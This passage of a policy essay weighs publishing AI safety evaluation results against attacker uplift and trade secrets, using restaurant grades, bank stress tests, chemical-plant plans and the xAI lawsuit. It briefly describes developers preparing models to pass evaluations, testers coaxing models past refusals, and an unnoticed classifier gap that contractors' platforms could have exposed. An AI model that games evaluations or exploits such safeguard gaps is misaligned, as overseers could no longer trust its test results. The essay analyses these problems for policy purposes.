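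Scores could have risen because inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie checked whether fewer people were falling ill. They compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of the state, and used admissions for other digestive disorders as a second comparison. They concluded that the cards had cut food-related admissions by 20%.

Nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

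Ho and colleagues had meant to build on the finding with a randomised trial of grades in Seattle and its surrounding county. While designing it, they found that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much that the trial would struggle to detect even a 20% effect. This made them wonder why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles. They obtained hospital records for 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used five years, and added decades of data on laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

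The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which struck southern California in the mid-1990s and seems to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced the grade cards. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades, but its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found almost the same apparent effect.

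Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply. They reported that illness had fallen clearly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That could have happened, but unlike the outbreak, it would not explain why salmonella began to fall before the rule existed, or why it then fell twice as fast in those counties as in Los Angeles.

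The grades may still have done some good. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warned that better research designs lack the statistical power to detect even large effects on illness. So customers and restaurants probably responded to the grades, but nobody knows whether fewer people got sick as a result.

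Publishing a grade can also change how people award it. The Transparency Policy Project, which tracks disclosure rules, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. AI developers often grade their own models, so they have a stronger incentive to be lenient than a county inspector does.

Where people see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* tested this with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. When hygiene scores appeared on Yelp, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. Few people choosing an AI model will look for similar information deep in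 a long system card.

### Bank stress tests

Published bank stress tests are closer to what a full AI testing regime would be, because regulators require the test as well as its publication. In early 2009 US regulators tested whether the 19 largest banking companies could survive a deeper recession. They used the same scenario for every company, checked the companies' estimates, and published the results for each company that May. Ten companies needed more capital, $74.6 billion in total, and had to raise it, with the government ready to supply the money if investors would not.

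Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010) that investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but learned from the stress test results how large the gaps were. An AI developer that reports only that a model was below a threshold leaves out this kind of detail.

European regulators had less success the next year. They required a test and published the results, but the test was too easy. Only seven of the 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two biggest banks passed, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, in large part because of its banks' losses.

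In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?* (2014), Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra weighed the arguments for and against disclosure. Disclosure helps investors discipline risky banks, but it may also encourage banks to choose assets that will do well in the test over better long-term investments. Investors can overreact to a public result and start a run that destroys a weak bank. Regulators may also learn less from market prices if traders rely on the published results instead of doing their own research.

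The danger of runs has no close equivalent in AI, since a model does not become more dangerous because people have lost confidence in it, but AI developers can also be tempted to prepare for the test. A developer can train a model to refuse the requests that evaluators use, or focus on the risks it must report and neglect the rest. Dranove and Jin describe similar behaviour in hospitals, where published death rates can encourage surgeons to avoid the sickest patients. Evaluators can make preparing for the test harder by keeping some questions secret and changing them often, while still publishing how they run the tests.

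### When disclosure works

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared a wide range of disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works through a cycle in which people use the information in their decisions, and companies notice the change and respond. The conditions they set out follow from this cycle. Ho and colleagues point out that the book's case for restaurant grading as a model for other policies was based entirely on the Los Angeles evidence. But the inventory and the stress tests support much of the same reasoning.

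Disclosure can help only if missing information is a large part of the problem and companies can improve. AI meets both conditions reasonably well. Outsiders lack basic facts about tests and internal models, and developers can add safeguards, repair faulty monitoring or delay a release. Developers also take notice of criticism, as OpenAI showed when it published a report on the Hugging Face attack.

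Disclosure also depends on some agreement about what to measure, and AI has little. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that experts disagree over what meaningful transparency involves. Developers use different tests and thresholds, so they are harder to compare than factories that report in pounds or banks tested against the same recession. This matters more as new laws increasingly treat safety frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account, a trend noted by Stelling and colleagues. The closest thing to a shared test was METR's pilot at four companies, which took part voluntarily.

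For disclosure to work, the people who receive the information need the means and motive to act on it when they are making a decision. Customers have little motive when the danger is to other people, and ordinary citizens have no decision to make when a model comes out. Investors, business partners, competitors and legislators are more likely to act. The inventory seems to have worked largely through share prices. Anthropic's plan to go public could expose it to the same pressure, though investors will care about a catastrophic risk only to the extent that they expect it to cost the company money.

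Fung, Graham and Weil also stress the accuracy of disclosures, which requires enforcement. Enforcement of AI disclosure is weak in the American states because officials there see little of the evidence behind a company's statements. The EU's AI Office is better placed to check such statements.

The hardest condition for AI to meet is that society must be able to tolerate uneven improvement. Disclosure leaves each company to decide how to respond, so some improve a lot and others hardly change. This is tolerable for restaurants, because a few dirty kitchens make a limited number of people ill. With catastrophic risks, a single developer that ignores the pressure could do more damage than all the others prevent, and publishing its results would not stop it.

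## The objection that publication helps attackers

Anyone can read a published test result, including someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. A detailed report might show such a reader which model to use, which parts of the work it helps with and where its safeguards are weak. For example, the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, states that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio published the figure to improve safety, but someone planning an attack could use it to choose a model.

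Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 includes several cases in which scientific researchers used its models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. A biological attack could kill so many people that even a small increase in its likelihood might outweigh the benefits of a better-informed public.

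### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a guide to Bostrom's terms, lists several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people could already have known.

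A biology evaluation can involve all of these. A model's full answer to a test question might be a data hazard, and an alarming score might be an attention hazard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes itself as an attention hazard, because it shows that language models can help people with little biology training match or outperform experts. The team published anyway, reasoning that withholding the findings would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who design safeguards.

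The risk that publication will draw attackers' attention to a dangerous capability matters less when that capability is already widely known. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states in its introduction that the company treats all three models in the family as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. Once that is public, a detailed score adds little to an attacker's general idea that the models might be useful.

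*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway, or if they cannot understand and apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it. Defenders gain if the information is new to them, if an effective defence exists, and if they can spread that defence easily. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably improves security less in AI than in computer security.

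Their analysis mostly concerns research that an attacker could apply directly, such as the code for a text generator. Test results can't be applied this way. If a model is public, an attacker can try it for the price of a subscription, so a published score mainly saves the attacker time. If a model is only available inside a company, an attacker would have to steal it to use it, though a foreign intelligence service might learn from a high score which model to steal.

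People can disagree about whether publication does more harm than good because the answer depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose that publishing a result adds a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills a million people. That causes one extra death on average. Suppose also that the chance of such an attack was already one in a thousand, and that outside criticism of the published result leads to safeguards that cut this chance by 1%. That saves ten lives on average. If criticism cut the chance by only 0.05%, publication would do more harm than good. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as public control over science, so a result that helps attackers slightly might still be worth publishing.

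### What each layer gives away

A developer can publish some parts of an evaluation and withhold others. The invented biology trial has six layers of detail.

| Layer | What an attacker would gain | What a critic would gain |
|---|---|---|
| That the developer ran the trial | Almost nothing | Knowledge that a result exists |
| The conclusion that the risk is low with safeguards on | A rough hint about how useful the model is | A claim to hold the company to |
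| The scores of 60% and 40%, the plausible range and the threshold | Some help in choosing a model | Evidence that the true gap may be above the threshold |
| The method, including the graders' disagreements and the software fault | Little, if it omits ways around the safeguards | Most of what is needed to find errors |
| The questions and marking guide | Possibly a guide to the difficult steps | A way to check that the test measured the right ability |
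| The transcripts | Possibly usable instructions, and prompts that produce them | A way to check the grading |

Publishing the test questions helps attackers much more than publishing the rest of an assessment, which already gives critics most of what they need. But a critic who suspects that the questions were too easy needs to see some of them.

*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how much hazardous biology AI models reveal, offers a partial solution. Its release policy makes the scoring rules, analysis code and overall results public, along with edited descriptions of its 24 core scenarios. These descriptions use placeholders for restricted substances, quantities and procedures, so readers can see how the test works without learning anything dangerous.

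Disclosing test methods also requires some care. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system, rather than just testing for them, could be sensitive to share. A developer could, for instance, report that its testers spent two weeks getting a model to stop refusing without explaining how they did it. Outsiders also need to know how often a safeguard such as a filter fails, but few need the wording that defeats it.

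### STREAM and current system cards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with volunteers.

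Most of the criteria belong to the score and method layers. They cover the number of questions, the agreement between graders, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty of the result and the human baseline. A developer should also state what result would have changed its conclusion and describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean. In the invented trial, similar rules would have revealed the range of 4 to 36 points and the graders' disputes.

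Only one criterion calls for test content, in the form of a sample question and answer. The developer may black out major parts if readers can still see how difficult the task is. McCaslin and colleagues give an example with the pathogen, the modification and every step of the protocol redacted, but with a note that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

Under the STREAM reporting standard, a developer can show a detail that is too sensitive to publish to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report without losing points. Biosecurity specialists helped write the standard, and the team changed or removed criteria that reviewers considered sensitive. This suggests that developers can safely publish most of what a critic needs. However, STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test could still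 get full marks if the developer described it fully.

Some system cards already disclose a good deal about weapons-related testing. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains the scale experts used to rate the model's help with weapons scenarios, from 0 for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search to 4 for rare insights that few experts could provide. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The card also describes the model's weaknesses, including calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Its account of these exercises includes no prompts or transcripts.

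Critics were able to raise substantial objections to the published assessment without needing dangerous details. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, but objected that this conclusion relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. It also estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Its most serious complaint was that no third party appeared to have checked the biological and chemical findings.

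Developers also leave out information that would hardly help an attacker. The next card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, reports an exercise in which no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biology, but asked what number would have crossed it. Under STREAM, the developer would state that number, which is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

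### How computer security handles flaws

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and publish the details once the maker has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this often favours defenders. The maker can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, so secrecy protects people only for a while. AI has probably shortened that period. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers can search with AI too.

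OpenAI borrowed this approach in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then published their own replica to show that a partial release was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with software holds, because some weaknesses have no easy fix. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

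Delayed disclosure therefore suits some AI findings better than others. A hole in a safeguard is much like a software flaw, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can close the hole for everyone at once. Anthropic's faulty classifier setting is an example. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, until April 2026 an attacker could probably have used the models without the biology filter by getting a job with one of the company's contractors. Disclosing the hole while it was open would have been reckless, but the company had closed it by August.

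A dangerous ability is harder to fix than a flaw in a safeguard, especially if people can download the model, because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that others already have. Delaying publication may still give governments and hospitals time to prepare, but the delay doesn't end with a repair. A rule could require companies to publish flaws in safeguards after repairing them or by a fixed date, so that a company couldn't keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

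### Worst-case plans for chemical plants

The United States faced a similar choice over chemical plants in the late 1990s. Under the Clean Air Act, more than 15,000 facilities had to estimate the effects of a serious leak, including how far the chemical would spread and how many people lived within that distance. Congress wanted the public to see these plans, and the EPA designed an electronic form that it could put on the internet. The EPA hoped publicity would push companies to prevent accidents, as it had with the Toxics Release Inventory. The FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for the best plant to attack.

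The EPA posted the plans without the accident scenarios, but people could still request the scenarios under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999 Congress blocked such requests for at least a year. It told the president to weigh the added risk of terrorism against the incentive that publicity would give companies to prevent accidents, and then issue a rule.

The resulting rule, the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), set up reading rooms where a member of the public could see paper copies of the scenarios for up to ten facilities a month. Visitors could take notes but not make copies. The less sensitive information, such as the safety systems at each plant, went online. People could also enter an address on a website to learn whether an accident might reach it. The government set up 55 reading rooms, according to a notice on FR Tracker,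 and the EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* still directs the public to them.

The agencies expected open publication to reduce accidents significantly, but they could not estimate how many lives it would save or how many deaths it would cause. They chose restrictions partly because the danger from terrorists would begin immediately, while companies would take time to become safer. No one had yet deliberately caused such a release in the United States, though police had stopped two recent plots.

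Critics argued that the reading rooms would waste much of the benefit of disclosure, because the agencies had found that people use information more when it is easy to get. At ten facilities a month, one person would need about 125 years to read the scenarios for 15,000 facilities. That limit would hinder both a terrorist looking for the deadliest target and a journalist looking for the most dangerous plant. Qualified researchers could get fuller access.

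Two features of the rule would be useful for AI. The agencies separated the parts of each plan by sensitivity instead of keeping the whole plan secret. And two public bodies with different priorities decided how to separate them, after publishing a proposal and answering objections, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to withhold. The reading rooms would work less well for AI. The monthly limit still let most people see the scenarios for plants near their homes, but a frontier model could endanger people anywhere, so access to its test results can't depend on where someone lives.

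### Secrecy and weak safeguards

Secrecy can also make an attack easier by hiding weak safeguards from people who would demand better ones. Anthropic's classifier gap was still open when the company published its February 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, that report had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The company didn't know about the gap, so secrecy did not cause the mistake. But outsiders could not have caught it either, because they couldn't see where the filters were running.

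Anthropic said it published such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Disclosure after the repair also let readers examine the evidence that nobody had misused the models. Anthropic had used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people sent during the eleven months, and this flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Critics can now ask how often the screening model misses misuse, and the answer would not help attackers.

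Companies may also withhold more than safety requires. Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal records and had it review part of the August risk report. The review criticised the company for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, and suggested that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticism fair. It may also redact for other reasons, such as protecting intellectual property from rivals. Anthropic's policy aims to give a brief reason for each redaction but warns that many of these reasons will be very general.

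*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure to stop safety exceptions from becoming "a cover for selective opacity". For each restriction, a committee would record who could misuse the material, how much harm they might do, and whether redaction or controlled access would be enough. A public log would list the kinds of material withheld, the committee members who signed, and a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. Readers of the invented trial would at least know that the transcripts existed and when the developer would next consider releasing them. A committee made up only of the developer's staff might still withhold too much.

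### Details that combine and cannot be taken back

Sorting information into layers depends on people being able to judge each detail separately, but harmless details can become harmful in combination. One report might show which model is best at a certain kind of laboratory problem, and another might show how often that model refuses dangerous requests. The two reports together are more useful to an attacker than either is alone.

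The agencies used this argument to justify the chemical-plant rule. When critics pointed out that much of the information was already public, the agencies replied that nobody had yet gathered it into a single searchable collection. They worried less about handwritten notes, which would take a long time to turn into a database. That is less reassuring now that AI models can collect and organise scattered facts quickly.

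Shevlane and Dafoe suggest a way to take combinations into account. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication on the grounds that someone else will soon publish the same thing. A developer could likewise ask what an attacker could piece together if every company published the same kind of detail. Without some limit, though, this argument would justify withholding almost anything, since any fact might be the one an attacker lacks. A developer that relies on it should be able to explain, at least to an independent reviewer, which other facts make the detail dangerous.

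A company also can't take back a transcript once thousands of people have downloaded it, but it can release a withheld one later. This is a good reason to be cautious at first about publishing test questions and transcripts, which may stay dangerous long after the model is obsolete. It is a weaker reason to withhold scores, because they are much less useful to critics once the company has released the model.

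*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. Some wanted access to depend on a reader's security clearance or legal role. Participants also thought that the structure of a risk model (the steps that could lead to harm) was often more useful to share than its exact numbers, which may be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. For test results, however, critics usually need the numbers to see how close a model came to a threshold.

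### Tests that use classified information

Some tests may be impossible to run without secret information. To grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons, for example, an examiner has to know the correct answers, which governments may classify. In that case the questions and marking guide are secret, and a detailed breakdown of the results could be too, because marking an answer as correct confirms it. A single overall score would reveal much less.

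Developers have little choice about whether to publish material that is sensitive for national security. Anthropic's policy, like California's law, allows such material to be redacted, and outside reviewers of the company's risk reports may not reveal it either.

The government could still disclose which agency ran the test, when, on which version of the model, and whether the safeguards were on. It could also state whether it agrees with the developer's public conclusion. STREAM's provision for statements by independent bodies would fit this case well. Readers would have to trust the agency, which may be difficult if the government wants to use the model itself or wants a domestic company to stay ahead of foreign rivals. The statement would be more credible if the agency had to publish one for every model it tested, including when it disagreed with the developer.

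The public can learn that a government influenced a model's release without learning why. OpenAI wrote that before launching its GPT-5.6 models, it showed the US government what they could do, and that it first released them only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Readers can tell from this statement that officials wanted a limited release, but not whether a test result worried them or how serious it was.

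## The objection that publication gives away trade secrets

Developers also withhold details to protect their business. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over a law on training data, it argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for building its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Parts of a risk report could help a rival in this way, but much of what companies would rather keep quiet falls outside the legal definition of a trade secret.

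### What counts as a trade secret

The main US federal statute on trade secrets, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by legitimate means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted the same year, covers information that specialists in the field don't generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect.

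Both laws target people who steal secrets or break a confidence. A rival that works out the same thing independently breaks neither law. The directive also leaves in place any law that requires companies to reveal secrets in the public interest. A company can therefore cite the loss of a trade secret as a drawback of a disclosure rule, but that doesn't settle whether the drawback outweighs the rule's benefits.

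Training details fit the definition of a trade secret best. Developers spend heavily to find the right mixture of data or a technique that makes training more efficient, and a rival could start using either at once. Computing budgets fit less well, because outsiders can often estimate them from chip purchases and the size of data centres. A budget broken down by research project fits better, because rivals could learn from it which ideas the company is prioritising.

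Some test methods are worth protecting, such as a cheaper way to run a difficult evaluation. But many evaluations use public benchmarks, and developers sometimes want rivals to adopt their safety tests. The case for secrecy is usually weakest for test results, because once a model is on sale, a rival can buy access and measure most of its abilities. Results for unreleased models are harder for rivals to learn. US law can also protect knowledge of what doesn't work, so a list of failed training methods might qualify as a trade secret because it would save a rival from trying them.

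Critics sometimes need a training detail to interpret a test result. In a court brief supporting California's law, AI researchers warned that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). A contaminated model was trained on the test questions, so its score overstates its ability. A developer could report how it checked for contamination, and what it found, without listing its training data.

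### Competitive loss and embarrassment

Publication can hurt a company by helping a rival make a better product, or by making customers, investors and politicians think less of the company. Trade-secret law is meant to prevent only the first of these losses. The table applies this distinction to six items that a risk report might contain.

| Item | Who loses if it is public | Claim to trade-secret protection |
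|---|---|---|
| The score on a biology test, with its margin of error | The developer's reputation, if the score is alarming | Weak, especially after release |
| How graders marked the test | Almost nobody, though a rival could copy the method | Weak, unless the method is new and costly to develop |
| Test problems taken from the company's own research | The developer, because rivals could see what it is working on | Strong |
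| The computing power used for training | The developer, if rivals can't already estimate it | Moderate |
| How much each internal technique speeds up research | The developer, because rivals would know which to copy | Strong |
| A software fault in a test, or an employee's objection to the conclusion | The developer's reputation, and the managers who overlooked it | Very weak |

A rival can learn what to build from the breakdown in the fifth item, whereas an overall estimate of how fast research is going, such as 1.97, shows only that something is working.

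A US appeals court drew a similar line in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), a case about safety data for implanted eye lenses. The court held that the data were not trade secrets under the federal freedom of information law. Other business information could be withheld if releasing it would cause competitive harm, but the court said that embarrassing publicity did not count as such harm. European law leaves companies slightly more room to argue, because the directive's preamble mentions harm to a company's "business or financial interests". But the information must still be valuable because it is secret, and it is hard to see why a rival would value knowing about a fault in another company's software.

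### The argument about speeding up rivals

Developers also argue that if the leading company publishes what makes its research fast, less careful companies may reach dangerous abilities sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. This reason for secrecy is harder to dismiss, and Anthropic gave it for redacting parts of METR's assessment of the company's research speed.

The same redactions also protect the company's valuable lead over its competitors. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data, methods and computing power from its technical report in March 2023, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

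Published methods can help other developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its reasoning model R1, and about a week later Hugging Face began an open project to reproduce it. A result published without its method can also help, by showing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI published charts showing that its o1 model did better when it reasoned for longer. It did not publish the training method, but several competitors released reasoning models within months. They may have been working on the idea already, so it is hard to say how much time the charts saved them.

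Most test results would save a rival much less. Nobody can build a better model from knowing that beginners with AI help got 60% of the steps right in the invented biology trial. The acceleration argument is strongest for information about what caused rapid progress, and it supports withholding the details of a technique more than withholding its overall effect.

Readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether a company is protecting the public or its profits, but what the company redacts and what it publishes elsewhere can offer some evidence. A company worried about safety should be willing to publish a better safeguard even if rivals would benefit. If it redacts a safeguard whose details wouldn't help attackers, the reason is probably commercial. A company that tells investors how much AI speeds up its research also has little reason to remove the same figure from a risk report. If it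 redacts unflattering results that no rival could use but publishes impressive ones, it is probably protecting its reputation.

When a company says that publishing a passage would give away trade secrets, an independent reviewer could ask which developers could use the passage, what they would do with it and roughly how much time it would save them. A good answer might be that a rival with enough chips could copy a training method within a month. If the company says only that the passage is sensitive, the reviewer should be sceptical. A redaction made for commercial reasons could still slow a reckless competitor, so the company's motive matters mainly because the company is the one estimating how much the passage would help rivals, and it benefits from a high estimate.

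### Company secrets in government files

Information that isn't a trade secret can still be legally confidential once a government has it. In 2011 the *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in South Dakota, asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received from food stamps. The department refused, citing an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information. For decades, courts had generally required proof that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm, and a trial court decided that there wasn't enough proof in this case.

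The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held, six to three, that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner doesn't have to prove substantial competitive harm. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three justices who dissented on this point, would have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

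Suppose a developer gave a federal agency its full report on the invented trial and the agency promised to keep it private. Under the old test, a journalist could have argued that no competitor would gain from learning about the software fault. Now the agency could probably withhold the report because the company keeps such reports private. A 2016 amendment, which came too late for the newspaper's request, also requires agencies to foresee harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, but courts have disagreed about what kind of harm counts. Congress could avoid the problem by writing a publication duty into any new AI law, because *Argus Leader* interpreted a statute, not the Constitution.

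### Compensation for lost secrets

The Constitution limits what a new law can require. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the EPA test data on its pesticides, and a later law allowed the agency to disclose the health and safety data. The court held that disclosure could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law guaranteed confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law, because it had knowingly accepted the new conditions in return for the right to sell its products.

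Massachusetts lost a similar dispute in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). It had required cigarette makers to list the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish, and a federal appeals court found that this would take the companies' property. The lists were close to recipes, which made them more like an AI developer's training methods than its test scores. A law that announces its terms in advance and requires companies to disclose safety results is therefore easier to defend in court than one that requires the recipe for a product already on sale.

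xAI's case tests these limits. The California law it is challenging, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics, such as sources, approximate size and whether the data include personal information. In December 2025 xAI sued in federal court and asked for an injunction to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. He accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its own secrets too general and abstract, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, explain.

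*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) gives arguments for each side. The law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it, which strengthens xAI's claim that it expected confidentiality. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. OpenAI's was especially general, so if the state accepts it, xAI will struggle to show that it has to reveal anything valuable. Readers also wouldn't learn much from a summary that general. Sokhansanj adds that the redaction clause in SB 53 makes a similar claim against that law less likely to succeed.

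### Compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish something also regulates its speech, so companies can challenge it under the First Amendment. The result depends heavily on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set them out:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
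- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement reasonably relates to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose the costs, because a business has little interest in withholding plain facts about its services.

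Later courts have applied this reasoning more cautiously. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post notices about services that included abortion, finding that abortion was far from an uncontroversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked another California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that the state could require companies to publish their existing policies, but objected to making them address fiercely debated topics in the state's terms.

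*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is less famous but may be more worrying for AI risk assessments. The same court blocked a requirement that online services write reports on the risks their products posed to children. It applied strict scrutiny because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. The reports were for the state, not for publication, so keeping an assessment confidential doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

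Judge Bernal applied *Central Hudson* to AB 2013. He thought that information about training data is commercial speech because it helps people choose between AI models, and that the law was probably constitutional on the evidence so far. But the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), leaves xAI "a distinct possibility" of winning later. It might win, for example, by showing that the summaries are of little use to customers or that the state asked for more than it needed.

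xAI appealed. It pointed out that mere "consumer curiosity" is not a sufficient interest and argued that the judge had relied on speculation about what California might prove later, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). On November 18 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision, and the court had published no ruling by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. AB 2013 remains in force.

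No developer appears to have sued over SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois law, but the appeal could affect all three. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could undermine almost any disclosure law. Opponents of the suit quoted in the article think this is unlikely, but they worry that even under the intermediate test, companies would have stronger grounds to sue and could delay new rules.

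SB 53's rules on safety frameworks are easier to defend than its rules on summaries of catastrophic risk. Developers write their own frameworks, so publishing them resembles publishing an existing policy. For the summaries, developers have to make a judgement using the state's definition of the risk. California might also struggle to call the summaries commercial speech, since they matter little to customers, and a model used only inside the company has no customers. The state would probably have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would still have to show that the law was narrowly tailored.

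Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. In the invented trial, the two scores, the number of volunteers and the plausible range are facts, while "the risk is low" is a judgement. Critics of the current summaries want the same facts, so a law that required them might be more informative and easier to defend. However, each extra detail gives a company another chance to argue that the law is more extensive than necessary.

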